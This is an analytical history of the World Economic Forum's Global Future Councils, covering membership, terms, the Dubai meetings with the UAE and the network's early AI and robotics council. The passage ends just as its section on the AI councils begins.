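# The World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils and their work on artificial intelligence

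## The first expert councils and their replacement in 2016

The Global Future Councils are groups of invited experts who advise the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that holds the January meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Each council has about 20 members and a single theme, and the 2025-2026 term has 37 councils. The network began in 2008 as the Global Agenda Councils, and its yearly gathering in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also dates from that year. It took its present name in 2016, and artificial intelligence has been on its agenda since then.

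Klaus Schwab, a German-born engineer and economist, founded the Forum in 1971 as a non-profit foundation under Swiss law. *A Partner in Shaping History*, the Forum's own account of its first fifty years, gives the starting endowment as 25,000 Swiss francs, the profit from the first Davos conference. Most of the Forum's money now comes from companies' membership and partnership fees, and it counts about 1,000 companies as partners. In January 2015 the Swiss government recognised it as an "international institution for public-private cooperation" and granted it privileges like those of the United Nations and the Red Cross. But the Forum has no treaty basis and cannot make or enforce rules. Its councils' recommendations are not binding, so a council gets results only if it persuades someone who controls a budget or a ministry to act.

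### The Global Agenda Councils, 2008 to 2016

The Forum launched the idea of the councils in 2007 and assembled the first ones the following year. It said it was concerned that leaders thought in the short term and experts thought in silos. To address this, it planned to assign 15 to 30 people from different professions and regions to each issue, and then have the groups talk to one another. Each council was to meet four times a year, three times online and once in person at the Summit on the Global Agenda. The Forum also wanted the councils to feed its own activities and to "deliver value to its partners, members and other communities", so from the beginning they were partly a service to the companies that fund it.

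The first Summit took place in Dubai on 7-9 November 2008, during the financial crisis. Gulf News' *World Economic Forum opens inaugural Summit on Global Agenda in Dubai* put the attendance at 700 people and the number of councils at more than 60. The exact number was 68, according to both the Forum's history and *Global Threats, Coordinated Responses*, an Agence Global column by Rami Khouri, a journalist who took part. That is about ten people per council, well short of the planned minimum of 15, so either many members did not attend or the councils were not yet full.

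Khouri's column is a useful record because it came out within days of the gathering. The participants' main recommendation was a "fundamental reboot" of the systems that drive economies, markets and societies. They also wanted more disclosure of information, and global rules that would not stifle entrepreneurs. The organisers set aside one morning for people to move between councils, and Khouri was struck by how often one group's problem affected another's. For example, climate change affects water, water affects farming, and failing farms push people to migrate. Khouri was impressed, but argued that one-off gatherings have little impact unless they lead to mechanisms that companies, governments and charities keep running.

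The Forum tried to build on the reboot by launching the Global Redesign Initiative, a review of the institutions of global governance, at Davos in 2009. It put the councils to work on the review. Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013), a commentary on the project, counted 40 Global Agenda Councils and industry bodies that drafted proposals, each for its own theme. One of the project's ideas was that mixed groups of companies, governments and other organisations should partly replace decision-making between governments. The commentary objected, in its title, that the Forum was seeking too much influence. People inside the network later made nearly the opposite complaint.

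By 2011 the network had grown to more than 1,000 members and produced over 70 reports from a year's work, according to Oksana Myshlovska, then an associate director of the councils at the Forum. In *Complex Global Issues Explored in the World Brain Trust's Annual Reports*, Myshlovska highlighted proposals for an index of ocean health and a mutual-aid framework to make the internet more resilient. A year later the annual report covered 78 councils, Martina Gmür, the head of the network, said in an interview for the Forum's *Pathways to transformation* (2012). Recent additions included a council on robotics and smart devices.

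The network peaked in the 2014-2016 term. The World Economic Forum's *1,500 world leaders, pioneers and experts volunteer to tackle global challenges* (2014) announced 86 councils with some 1,500 volunteer members. They included Al Gore, Gordon Brown and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has funded research into the risks of AI. The themes ranged from the Arctic to supply chains, with artificial intelligence and robotics as a single theme. The network was meant to break down silos but had by then developed its own, so six of the 86 councils were "meta-councils". The World Economic Forum's *Seventh Summit on the Global Agenda Aimed at Shaping the Transformations* (2014) explains that these drew experts from across the network to deal with questions too broad for any one council.

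Not everyone on the list attended the Summit in Dubai that November, which drew a little over 1,000 experts. For the next one, in Abu Dhabi in October 2015, the World Economic Forum's *Summit on the Global Agenda 2015 to Tackle Global Challenges* (2015) gave a figure of over 900. The Abu Dhabi Summit was the last under that name.

### The announcement of June 2016

Schwab wrote *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* in the last three months of 2015. The title is his term for the combined effect of new digital, physical and biological technologies, including AI, on how people live and work. The Forum had the book ready for its January 2016 meeting in Davos and made the idea the meeting's theme. Its regional meetings that year took up the same subject, followed by the expert network.

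The World Economic Forum announced the change on 28 June 2016 in *United Arab Emirates to Host Annual Meeting for Shaping the Future 2016* (2016). The statement is mainly about an agreement with the host government and covers the replacement of the whole network in one sentence. The Forum reasoned that governments, industries and communities had to respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and that the existing councils "will be recomposed as Global Future Councils" for this reason. The new councils were to work on "systemic change" in areas such as energy, mobility and infrastructure, and on technological breakthroughs, among which artificial intelligence was listed first, ahead of biotechnology. The statement did not mention how many councils there would be, which of the old ones would go, or how well the old ones had done.

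The Forum and the UAE government had originally agreed to hold an "Annual Meeting for Shaping the Future" in Dubai on 13-14 November. By 18 August the Forum was inviting journalists to the "Annual Meeting of Global Future Councils" in the same place on the same dates, and the World Economic Forum's *Online Media Accreditation Opens for Annual Meeting of Global Future Councils 2016* (2016) put the number of councils at 34. The Forum's own history dates the announcement of the new network to September, which is clearly too late. When the meeting opened, there were 35 councils and more than 700 experts, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forward Thinking* (2016).

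The themes had partly shifted as promised. Blockchain, artificial intelligence and autonomous vehicles were now prominent, but the environment, economic growth and cities remained. The focus on geography had faded. The first Summit in 2008 had teams for all the world's regions and for a few large countries, including Russia and China, and as late as 2014 there were councils on Africa and the United States. The June 2016 mandate mentions no region or country.

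### Two explanations for the change

The Fourth Industrial Revolution explains the new themes reasonably well, but a technological upheaval that is about to "change everything", as Schwab put it in the June statement, is not an obvious reason to cut the number of expert groups by more than half.

Usha Rao-Monari, a long-standing member of the network, explained the cut to WIRED UK in November 2018 by saying that there had been too many councils and that 80 to 90 per cent of them had ended without any outcome. This is one member's estimate, made two years after the event, not a count. The same article wrongly gives 86 as the number of councils for the whole of 2008 to 2014. There were 68 at the start and 78 in the 2012 report, and the figure of 86 belongs to the term that began in September 2014. The error doesn't affect Rao-Monari's point, but it makes any calculation from the percentage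 rough. Applied to 86 councils, the estimate would mean that roughly 9 to 17 had an outcome.

When the 2012-2014 term ended, the World Economic Forum listed achievements by six councils. Two months later it gave its first awards for the same term, and its *World's Biggest Brainstorming Meeting on the Global Agenda Opens* (2014) names six winners. Four councils appear on both lists, so together the lists cover eight of the roughly 80 councils, or about a tenth.

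The match with Rao-Monari's figure is striking, but it would be a mistake to lean on it. A press release collects the best stories, and the other seventy or so councils may have done useful things that made poor copy. The more informative exercise is to look at what the Forum thought worth listing:

- The council on energy security had the most substantial claim. Chinese authorities asked it to contribute to a reform of the pricing of coal and electricity, and according to the Forum it helped them set up a long-term mechanism.
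- The council on the intellectual property system worked with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, on a scheme that matches inventors in developing countries with patent lawyers who work for free. In 2014 this was a pilot in Colombia.
- The council on emerging multinationals created a mentoring and apprenticeship programme for young people, which the awards credited jointly to the council on youth unemployment.
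- The council on travel and tourism wrote a framework for "smart visas", which the Forum says entered the work of the G20 group of large economies under Mexico's leadership. It shared an award with the council on Africa for showing that tourism creates jobs.
- The council on the future of government published a toolbox of 30 successful state practices and presented the findings to more than 150 government leaders.
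- The council on the United States held round tables and presented its research to members of Congress at Davos.

The last two are activities, and the Forum did not report whether anyone governed differently afterwards. If the Forum described them accurately, the coal pricing, the patent scheme and the apprenticeships are outcomes, and the visa framework may be another.

Two of the six achievements on the Forum's list for 2012-2014 also seem to have begun earlier. Gmür was already presenting the youth programme as a success in June 2012, before the term started. More than 30 companies had signed up at Davos that January, each promising to hire, train and mentor ten young people a year, or a little over 300 places annually. Mexico chaired the G20 in 2012 and hosted its leaders that June, so at least some of the work on visas probably belongs to the previous term as well.

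WIRED UK cited water resources and plastic in the oceans as subjects on which the councils' work had led to results. Another example, from Gmür's interview, is a book on ageing that the head of the World Health Organization endorsed and sent to its offices. The old network did produce some results, then, but these cases are consistent with Rao-Monari's estimate, which allows for a dozen or so successes. On this evidence, her figure of 80 to 90 per cent is believable if "outcome" means that somebody outside the Forum did something differently, but too harsh if a published report or a well-attended briefing counts.

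The two explanations are compatible, and probably both are true. The Forum seems to have been trying to get more out of the councils before Schwab's book appeared. The criteria for the 2014 awards included carrying out plans on schedule, and the 2015 Summit, with over 80 councils present, was organised around nine global challenges. Both steps suggest that the Forum had noticed that most councils were failing, though neither amounts to an admission of it. The Forum then used the Fourth Industrial Revolution as the theme for a reform it also had other reasons to make.

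The complaint continued after the number of councils was cut. John Beard, who directed the World Health Organization's work on ageing and sat on the council on human enhancement, spoke to the development news site Devex at the new network's second meeting, in November 2017. *In Dubai, WEF ponders a challenging future. Here's what we heard* (Anders, 2017) reports his frustration that the councils had no continuing programmes of work "that lead to something", though he acknowledged that their effects are not always obvious. By contrast, Richard Danziger of the International Organization for Migration, who sat on the council on migration, left with a concrete project to make it easier for skilled Africans to work in other African countries.

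### What changed and what stayed

The network shrank from 86 councils to 35 and from some 1,500 members to about 700. The Forum cut the number of councils but kept each one about the same size, at around 20 people. Technology became central to the councils' themes.

The old network had worked in two-year terms since 2012, although the World Economic Forum presents a two-year mandate as a feature of the new councils. The Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* now describes the new network as a "time-bound think-tank". If there was a real difference, it was in how firmly the Forum intended each council to end with its term. Under the old system, a council could continue from one term to the next, as those on youth unemployment and emerging multinationals did.

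Members still join by invitation and work without pay. The UAE remained the host, and the June 2016 statement described the new meeting as renewing a partnership that went back to the first Summit. The Forum has not always treated 2016 as a fresh start. Its video *Global Future Councils*, published ahead of a later Dubai meeting, dates the network to 2016, but the video's title credits the network with "15 years of impact".

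## How members are chosen and what a council does during its term

The current term runs from March 2025 to December 2026. The World Economic Forum's *The Network of Global Future Councils*, a short concept note, sets out the plan for it. The council on geopolitics is convenient to follow through the term because the Forum has published its question, its manager's name and its full list of members.

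### Setting up a council

The Forum picks the themes and assigns its own staff to them. The World Economic Forum's *2025-2026 Term of Global Future Councils*, a set of preliminary descriptions, lists a guiding question and at least one council manager for each council, but no members or co-chairs. The manager is the Forum employee who runs the council's operations and publications. The geopolitics council was to ask how leaders in government and business could build "mechanisms for strengthening collective security", and its manager was Jessica Margolis, who leads the Forum's work on geopolitics. In November 2026 the council's web page, the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Geopolitics*, still carried that question word for word. The Forum probably treats the question as a brief and doesn't expect members to reopen it, though the 20 foreign-policy experts may have found nothing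 to improve.

The concept note lists 35 councils, but the World Economic Forum now lists 37. It merged the planned councils on government technology and digital public infrastructure into one, and added three, on faith, on financing for nature and climate, and on aid. GhanaWeb's *WEF forms new council to rethink global development amid aid cuts* (2025) reported the formation of the aid council, under a slightly different name, in October 2025, seven months into the term.

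Two outside experts lead each council as co-chairs. For geopolitics they are Samir Saran, president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, and Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi. An apparently older version of the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Geopolitics* page has a different question and pairs Saran with Jane Harman, a former member of the US Congress, but has the same manager, Margolis. The theme is even older, since CEO Middle East's *Making the world a better place*, a 2019 interview with Mirek Dusek of the Forum's executive committee, mentions a geopolitics council that met in 2018. So the time limit in "time-bound think-tank" applies to appointments, and the Forum can renew a theme, a co-chair or a manager for as long as it likes.

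Each council also belongs to one of the Forum's ten centres, the departments that run its projects. Margolis works for the Centre for Regions, Trade and Geopolitics, which is the first to use what the geopolitics council produces.

### Entry by invitation

Nobody can apply to become a member. Outsiders mostly learn of appointments from members' employers. Circle of Blue (2025), a non-profit news organisation that covers freshwater, announced on 16 January 2025 that the Forum had appointed its managing director, J. Carl Ganter, to the council on energy. Invitations therefore went out at least six weeks before the launch. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII faculty to join World Economic Forum's Global Futures Councils* (2018) announced invitations to two researchers. Neither employer explained how the Forum had chosen them.

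The Forum doesn't explain how it chooses council members. Its concept note refers to "the most relevant and knowledgeable thought leaders" but gives no other selection criteria, no nomination procedure and no rule on conflicts of interest. The Forum's public pages on the network don't provide these details either. CEO Middle East asked Dusek how companies in the UAE could get involved and what the criteria were. Dusek answered that the Forum wants experts in companies who know the trends in their field and can share their knowledge, which would exclude hardly any candidates.

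The Forum was much more explicit about how it chose fellows, the most junior people in the network. Fellows were early-career researchers who took notes, drafted papers and chased members for contributions. In its 2020 and 2021 calls for applications, the Forum set out a profile (a postdoctoral post at a leading university, no tenure yet), asked for a CV and a letter of up to 500 words, and gave a deadline. Universities also nominated fellows. The current concept note does not mention the scheme.

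The Forum may have asked its funders to propose council members. A link in the 2020 call carries the label of an earlier mailing, a "nomination email" to "SPs", which may mean strategic partners, the Forum's term for its top tier of paying companies. Nothing else confirms this reading, and the label doesn't show how many members were chosen this way.

The missing conflict-of-interest rule matters more than the missing selection criteria. According to the University of Bristol's *Return to the World Economic Forum for Professor Jeremy O'Brien* (2016), the physicist Jeremy O'Brien became co-chair of the council on computing while working to bring quantum computers to market. The council's task included designing "innovative governance models" for computing. O'Brien was plainly qualified, and the Forum deliberately invites people from business. But without a published rule, readers of a council's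 paper cannot tell what its members had to declare, or to whom.

Members work unpaid, according to both calls for fellows. The 2025-2026 concept note does not mention pay, and none of the three documents mentions travel costs.

The World Economic Forum offers members contact with experts in other fields, outlets for their ideas on its website and at its events, and introductions to the companies and governments it works with. In exchange, it expects them to take part regularly in meetings and on TopLink, its online platform. It sets no minimum level of participation for the current term. In 2020 and 2021, the minimum was four online meetings a year, and fellows were expected to work up to four hours a week, so fellows and council managers probably did much of the writing.

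### Who the members are

The UAE government and the Forum presented the new term in May 2025, describing a network of 700 experts from more than 580 organisations in 93 countries. According to Aletihad's *UAE Government, WEF set stage for launching Global Future Councils in October* (2025), a third of the places on the councils go to business leaders, a third to academics and thought leaders, and a third to governments, international organisations and civil society.

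The geopolitics council does not look like that. Sorted by employer, its 20 members, co-chairs included, are:

- nine people from think tanks, among them the Brookings Institution and the Royal United Services Institute
- four from companies: PepsiCo, Bloomberg, the commodity trader Trafigura and an advisory firm
- three from universities
- two editors
- one from NATO's staff college and one from a peacebuilding organisation.

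No serving member of a national government is on the list. Business has between a fifth and a third of the seats, depending on whether the editors count as business. The shares of the other two groups in the formula depend on how the think tanks are classified. Counting them as thought leaders gives that group 12 seats and leaves two for governments, international organisations and civil society, while counting them as civil society leaves the academics with three. The split may still hold across all 37 councils, but the Forum has not published the figures needed to check.

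The councils have been criticized more sharply for where their members come from. Yoriko Kawaguchi, a former foreign minister of Japan, remarked in 2018 that most members came from developed Western economies. The country totals that the Forum and the UAE like to quote don't show how members are distributed. With 700 members from 93 countries, a single country could in principle supply 608 of them. The trend is mildly encouraging, since the 2020 network drew its more than 1,000 experts from only 81 countries, but most members could still come from Western countries.

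The geopolitics list fits Kawaguchi's remark. Thirteen of the 20 members work for organisations based in the United States or Europe, eight of them in the United States. The other seven work for organisations in Asia, including the Gulf, and none works for one based in Africa or Latin America. But an employer's location is a poor guide to where someone comes from. Juan Carlos Pinzón Bueno, listed under a Washington policy institute, was once Colombia's defence minister, and Fonteh Akum runs the Africa programme of another such institute. One council out of 37 is also a small sample, and Washington think tanks are unusually common in its field. Kawaguchi was probably right about where members work, but the information the Forum publishes isn't enough to tell whether the remark also holds for their nationalities.

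### How long a term lasts

The geopolitics council met online from March 2025 and in person in Dubai that October. The Forum also planned livestreamed discussions for selected councils from June 2025 to October 2026. The concept note schedules only one gathering in Dubai, whereas the previous term had two, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils*. In October 2026 the hosts held a new event in the usual slot, which Aletihad's *UAE, World Economic Forum launch Annual Meeting of Global Future Leaders* (2026) had announced in June.

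The Forum calls March 2025 to December 2026 a two-year term, although it is 22 months. Earlier terms varied more in length. WIRED UK reported in 2018 that councils had a one-year deadline. The change in the number of councils between 2018 and 2019 supports this, as do both calls for fellows, which said members were nominated for one year. Modern Diplomacy's *40 Global Future Councils Launched to Help Shape the Great Reset* carried the Forum's announcement of a term from October 2020 to September 2021. The Forum later "exceptionally extended" that term to June 2022 so that councils could finish their main work. Based on these dates, no term covered the eight months before March 2023.

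| Term | Length | Councils | Members | Source for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-2018 | Two years | 35 | 25 per council, about 875 in all | University of Bristol |
| 2018-2019 | One year | 38 | Nearly 700 at the Dubai meeting | World Economic Forum |
| 2019-2020 | One year | 41 | Over 700 | CEO Middle East |
| 2020-2022 | October 2020 to June 2022 | 40, later 37 | Over 1,000 | Modern Diplomacy |
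| 2023-2024 | March 2023 to December 2024 | 30 | Around 600 | World Economic Forum |
| 2025-2026 | March 2025 to December 2026 | 37 | Over 700 | World Economic Forum |

The membership column mixes two counts, because some sources give the number of council members and others the number of people who attended the meeting. In 2016 the councils should have had about 875 members, while a little over 700 experts came to Dubai. In 2019 the network had over 700 members, and over 600 people attended the meeting.

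The figures for 2025 are the most confusing. A fact sheet on the Dubai meeting, which the UAE government organised with the World Economic Forum, puts attendance at over 700 experts, out of a network of more than 780. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) puts it at 500. Because 37 councils of about 20 people each would have about 740 members, the fact sheet's attendance figure looks like a membership figure.

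### What the councils produce

Papers are the councils' most visible product. In the year before October 2020, the 41 councils produced over 40 reports and nearly 200 articles for the Forum's website, or about one report and five articles each. Some of the papers are practical, such as the agile governance council's toolkit for regulators dealing with fast-changing technology. In 2021, six councils combined their policy briefs on economic recovery into a single volume.

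In the current term, the council on leadership released its first publication in January 2026, ten months after the launch, according to the World Economic Forum. Other work announced at the Dubai meeting included four scenarios for jobs in 2030 and a roadmap for financing the fight against drug-resistant infections.

The geopolitics council has less to show. A month before the end of the term, its page featured three publications. One of them, the Global Cooperation Barometer for 2025, came out before the term began, and the other two probably did as well. The page may be out of date. Members' contributions are easier to find as quotations in the Forum's articles and as appearances at its meetings. In *Where systems are straining, progress is still possible*, Loss (2026) counted more than 100 council members, about one in seven, in 67 sessions at Davos in January 2026. Some of them, such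 as the economist Ricardo Hausmann and the historian Adam Tooze, are prominent enough that Davos might have invited them anyway, so it's hard to say how much of this participation is due to the councils.

The councils also advise the Forum itself. Dusek described the network as an advisory board that comments on existing projects and suggests new ones. Greetje Corporaal, one of the two Oxford researchers invited in 2018, also understood the job as advising, in her case on fairness and the future of work "to inform the Forum's New Economic Agenda". This advice rarely leaves a public record, so it is the hardest part of the councils' work to judge.

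The Forum also surveys the network's members as experts. For *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a yearly report with the consultancy McKinsey on how well countries work together, it sent a questionnaire in September 2025 to everyone in the current and previous terms. It received 224 responses and used the 171 that were complete enough. Balestrin and Margolis (2025), in *Regional cooperation in better state than global cooperation, experts say*, reported that 83 per cent of respondents found the world less cooperative than the year before, while 52 per cent saw cooperation within regions as unchanged or better.

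The two terms together had roughly 1,300 places, but some people served in both, so the usable answers represent between 13 and 24 per cent of those asked. The 83 per cent majority is large enough to hold despite a fair amount of bias in who replied, but the 52 per cent is not. It would be a stretch to present either figure as the view of the network. The Barometer uses the survey to supplement 41 statistical indicators.

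In its standard disclaimer, as printed in the Barometer, the World Economic Forum describes the findings as the result of a collaborative process that it "facilitated and endorsed", but adds that they do not necessarily represent its own views or those of all its members and partners. A council's paper is therefore best read as the work of the people named in it, written with the Forum's staff on a question the Forum chose. Articles on the Forum's website each carry a notice that the views are the author's alone.

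## The annual meeting in Dubai and the partnership with the UAE government

A council meets online for most of its term, and the whole network gathers in person only at the annual meeting in Dubai. The World Economic Forum plans two days for members to advance or finish their papers, meet councils with related themes, contribute to network-wide work and help prepare the Davos meeting in January. Members also meet their host, the UAE government, which has used the occasion to announce its own plans.

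### How the meeting works

The first meeting under the present name opened on 13 November 2016. The ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, attended the opening plenary. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the UAE's minister of cabinet affairs and co-chair of the meeting, spoke about forecasting the future of vital sectors, and Klaus Schwab listed four forces unsettling the world. According to the World Economic Forum's *UAE Minister Gergawi* (2016), the roughly 700 experts then had two days to produce ideas for the Davos programme two months later.

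Most of the work happens in small groups. In 2018, Arab News columnist Frank Kane described a huge hall in the Madinat Jumeirah resort that the Forum had divided into 38 pods around central hubs. Each pod covered one subject and held roughly a dozen of the meeting's nearly 700 participants. Kane spent an hour with the group on the new economy, which discussed whether automation destroys jobs and whether anything measures wellbeing better than gross domestic product. The geopolitics group was smaller and felt more American. It debated when outside powers should intervene in another country and why Western technology companies had grown wary of Chinese partners.

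Plenaries and some other sessions are public. TRENDS MENA reported that the Forum planned to livestream more than 13 sessions in 2024. That year's meeting opened with a press conference that included the UAE's minister for AI and a council co-chair.

By 2025 the meeting had grown to three days, 14-16 October, and the Forum held it together with its annual cybersecurity meeting for the first time. The organisers grouped the 37 councils under six topics: technology, economy, society, environment, governance and health. Mid-East.info's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils and Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) also announced new "Output Labs", a name that suggests the organisers wanted more finished work.

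The joint format may partly explain the partners' conflicting attendance figures. TRENDS MENA's *Building a secure future*, a summary from the end of the meeting, reports over 500 experts and 150 cybersecurity leaders, or about 650 people. The UAE's count of over 700 experts from 93 countries may therefore include the cybersecurity guests, although the meeting's fact sheet lists them separately. The fact sheet also describes the turnout as the highest since the councils began, which is wrong by either figure because the 2014 Summit drew more than 1,000 experts.

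Attendance has tended to fall, from about 700 in the first years to more than 450 at the meeting of 16-18 October 2023, according to TRENDS MENA (2023). The early meetings lasted two days in mid-November, but since 2023 they have lasted three days in mid-October.

There was probably no annual meeting in 2022, since no councils were in office that autumn. The pandemic fell within the 2020-2022 term, so any meeting in 2020 was almost certainly online.

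### The link to Davos

The Forum has promised every year that the councils' results will feed into Davos, but the councils don't choose the meeting's theme. Anders reported that Schwab announced the next Davos theme, "creating a shared future in a fractured world", in the opening session in November 2017, before the councils had met. Schwab's welcome the year before had already included the phrase "responsive and responsible leadership", which was the theme of the January 2017 meeting. So the councils can supply sessions, speakers and proposals for a programme the Forum has already outlined.

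Some of the proposals are specific. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils 2018 Closes With Call* (2018) names five that were "likely" to go forward to Davos. One was a privacy dashboard, modelled on a credit report, where people could see their data trails from across the internet and revoke permissions. Another was a platform to combat manipulated images, with a pilot due before the 2019 European elections. The council on biodiversity wanted an agenda that would bring companies into the UN's work on nature. Such a list is easy to check a year later, and the Forum would strengthen its case by publishing the results alongside the following year's list.

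Other ideas go into the Forum's own projects. The 2017 meeting produced "10 Visions for 2030", including one of people working alongside robots, and the Forum passed the recommendations to the 14 programmes it was then running, called "System Initiatives". The councils' contribution is easiest to trace when their members speak at Davos.

### What each partner brings and gains

The UAE provides the venue, political attention and a co-chair, Al Gergawi, who held the post at the first meeting and still held it in 2025. *Maktoum bin Mohammed receives President, CEO of World Economic Forum* (2025), a page on the government site maktoum.ae, reports that by then he also had a seat on the Forum's Leadership Council. It also records a meeting on the sidelines between Dubai's first deputy ruler, who is also the UAE's finance minister, and Børge Brende, then the Forum's president. Dubai offers the Forum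 this kind of access every autumn, which a private foundation would find hard to buy.

Under the agreement of June 2016, the results would also serve the UAE's own government projects, as part of what the country was to get in return. In 2017 the organisers built this into the programme. More than 100 senior UAE officials attended two "strategic sessions" on new technologies, where they discussed policy recommendations directly with council experts, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017). "We are the world's largest lab for your ideas", Al Gergawi told the experts. He announced a Centre for Future Readiness, a set of "future ambassadors" and, together with the Forum, global protocols for AI. One council also agreed to advise the country's new AI ministry informally.

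In 2018 Al Gergawi named three more initiatives that the government would try to carry out within a year: a report on promising ideas, an index to rank them and a government department to pursue them. The Forum and Al Gergawi's ministry also published a joint paper on personal data. The announcements suggest that the government wants to be the first to create new kinds of institution and finds it useful to announce them to several hundred foreign experts. The plans can still lead to action, since a country with a small central leadership can act on a suggestion faster than most. A willing minister is also very useful to a council whose recommendations aren't binding.

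The partnership gives the Forum a reliable host, and Dubai has held other Forum events too. The Forum's Young Global Leaders, people it selects early in their careers, held their summit there on 19-21 October 2023, starting the day after the councils' meeting closed. The Dubai Media Office's *Maktoum bin Mohammed witnesses launch of WEF’s Young Global Leaders Annual Summit* put attendance at around 500. In January 2026 the Forum added five centres to its network for new technologies, two of them in the UAE.

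Neither the Forum nor the UAE government appears to have published what the meeting costs or how they split the bill. Gulf Today (2024) described the government as host "in cooperation with" the Forum, which suggests that the government pays for the venue and much of the logistics. Whether it also pays for council members' flights and hotels matters more, because that would make them the UAE's guests as well as the Forum's advisers.

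### Whether ideas leave the room

Outsiders have had little chance to judge the discussions. In 2017 the Forum kept journalists out of the individual council meetings, and Anders had to rely on what members recounted afterwards. The Forum let Kane in a year later, on condition of not attributing anything to anyone. Some participants still hesitated because they didn't want half-formed ideas in print. That is a fair reason to close a brainstorming session, but closed sessions are somewhat at odds with one of the messages the Forum took from the 2017 meeting, that institutions should embrace "radical transparency" and consider holding their board meetings in public.

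The privacy of the meetings matters most when members have a commercial interest in the subject. The council on the humanitarian system included people from the UN refugee agency, the aid group Mercy Corps, Mastercard and the logistics company DHL. Naser Haghamed, who ran the charity Islamic Relief, told Anders that the group was planning a pilot project and considering digital identity, cash payments and vouchers "like what Mastercard has done". Relief agencies need better ways to pay people, but they are also potential customers for a payments company, so a reader of the council's eventual proposals would want to know how the discussion went.

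The 2025 fact sheet makes the largest claims about results. It credits the councils with 42 national policies and programmes, over $81 million in funding, an economic impact of $2.93 trillion and better lives for 716 million people. The last two figures belong to the Reskilling Revolution, a programme for training workers. The summary at the top describes the $2.93 trillion as already "generated", but the text below presents it as a projection. The fact sheet does not explain which council started the programme or what the councils contributed to it. The claim about the 42 policies would be stronger if the organisers had listed them, or at least named the countries. The count of 12,000 participants over 17 years averages about 700 a year, roughly a normal year's attendance, so it probably includes repeat participants more than once.

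The organisers also link the councils to European Union rules on reporting air pollution, which they say apply to more than 50,000 companies. An alliance that grew out of the councils' work wrote a guide to such reporting. But the EU made the rules, and the guide is weak evidence that the councils influenced them.

The Davos Compact is a smaller but better-supported example. The council on antimicrobial resistance drew it up to seek public and private money to reduce deaths from drug-resistant infections. By October 2025, more than 25 organisations had endorsed it, including foundations, healthcare providers and insurers. Its goal of saving over 100 million lives by 2050 is still a hope.

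Steffen Kern, a financial regulator, had more modest expectations in 2018. He thought the meetings would stimulate debate but not lead to immediate action. Kane left the hall "buzzing with ideas" and then wondered whether any of it would achieve anything. The Forum's own summary of 2017 supports Kern's view. Of the five councils it highlights, two had finished something: a paper on the use of data in cities, and four principles on human rights in machine learning. The other three had plans, such as a network of affordable brain laboratories in developing countries. Two days are enough to agree on a plan, but whether it survives depends on who works on it in the following months. John Beard of the World Health Organization complained about this that same weekend.

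If Kern is right, the meeting is worth holding as long as it is cheap and the debate is good. But the organisers advertise it in terms of trillions of dollars and hundreds of millions of people, which invites people to judge it by a standard it can't meet.

### The 2026 meeting and the network's future

On 30 June 2026 the UAE government and the Forum announced an "Annual Meeting of Global Future Leaders" for 13-15 October. Al Gergawi called it the continuation of a journey, and Aletihad reported the partners' statement that it would build on their work with the councils. The partners didn't say that it replaced the councils' meeting. The plan for the 2025-2026 term had included only one gathering of the councils, in 2025, so strictly speaking there was none to replace.

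In practice the new event replaced the old one. It had the same hosts, mid-October slot and resort, and its results were to help shape the agenda for Davos 2027, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تستضيف 700 قائد عالمي في الاجتماعات السنوية لقيادات المستقبل العالمية* (2026), a state news agency report. The Dubai Future Foundation joined as a partner. The programme had more than 60 sessions under six themes, beginning with AI, technology and human abilities.

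The partners invited a different set of guests: the Young Global Leaders, two other Forum communities called the Global Shapers and the Social Innovators, young Arab leaders from two separate initiatives, and people from sport and the arts. Al Bayan's *"القيادات العالمية الشابة" تلتقي في دبي لمشاركة الرؤى وبناء فرص المستقبل* (2026) lists 300 young leaders, 150 senior figures from the UAE government and 20 ministers among the 700 or so participants. That leaves about 230 places for company heads, academics and everyone else, or about 400 if the three groups overlapped completely. Either way, the full network of over 700 council members cannot have been there.

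Neither the June announcement nor Al Bayan's coverage mentions a role for the councils, though some members may well have come as individual experts. The leadership of the themes also suggests that the councils had little formal role. Co-chairs lead a council, but Sheikha Shamma bint Sultan led the science and innovation theme as an "executive fellow", according to The National's *Sheikha Shamma bint Sultan appointed WEF executive fellow for science and innovation* (2026). She is a member of an Emirati ruling family and heads several organisations working on sustainability. The 2026 event looks most like a merger of the two gatherings that Dubai hosted back to back in October 2023, with a larger share for the young leaders and a much smaller one for the councils.

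The current term ends this month, and the Forum does not appear to have announced another for 2027-2028, though this means little so far. Before the current term, the first public sign of an appointment came only in mid-January, so on the same timetable news of a new term would come early in 2027. The network has also resumed after a longer gap, in 2022 and 2023.

The next network, if there is one, may well be smaller. The Forum's annual report of September 2026 describes a "more focused and streamlined approach" to its initiatives and communities, and the councils are one of its larger communities. Schwab, who created the network and in October 2024 still called it "a major global force", no longer leads the Forum. Alois Zwinggi had succeeded Brende as president by the June announcement, in which he spoke of a dialogue between generations. A few days before the October meeting, the state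 news agency still called Zwinggi chair of the annual meetings of the Global Future Councils. That may be a mistake, or the partners may not have given up the old meeting. The clearest sign that they haven't would be a date for the councils to meet in Dubai in autumn 2027.

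## The councils on artificial intelligence

The Forum's expert network has had a council on AI since at least 2014, under changing names. The early councils covered broad subjects and published little. The current council has a narrower subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most intellectual tasks. It had published five papers by July 2026.

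### From robots to foundation models

In the last term of the Global Agenda Councils, 2014 to 2016, one council covered both AI and robotics. Corinna Lathan, who runs an engineering company, chaired it. The vice-chair was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In July 2015, many of the members signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter. The members signed as individuals, so the letter was not the council's work, but it is the best-known thing that people on the council did together.

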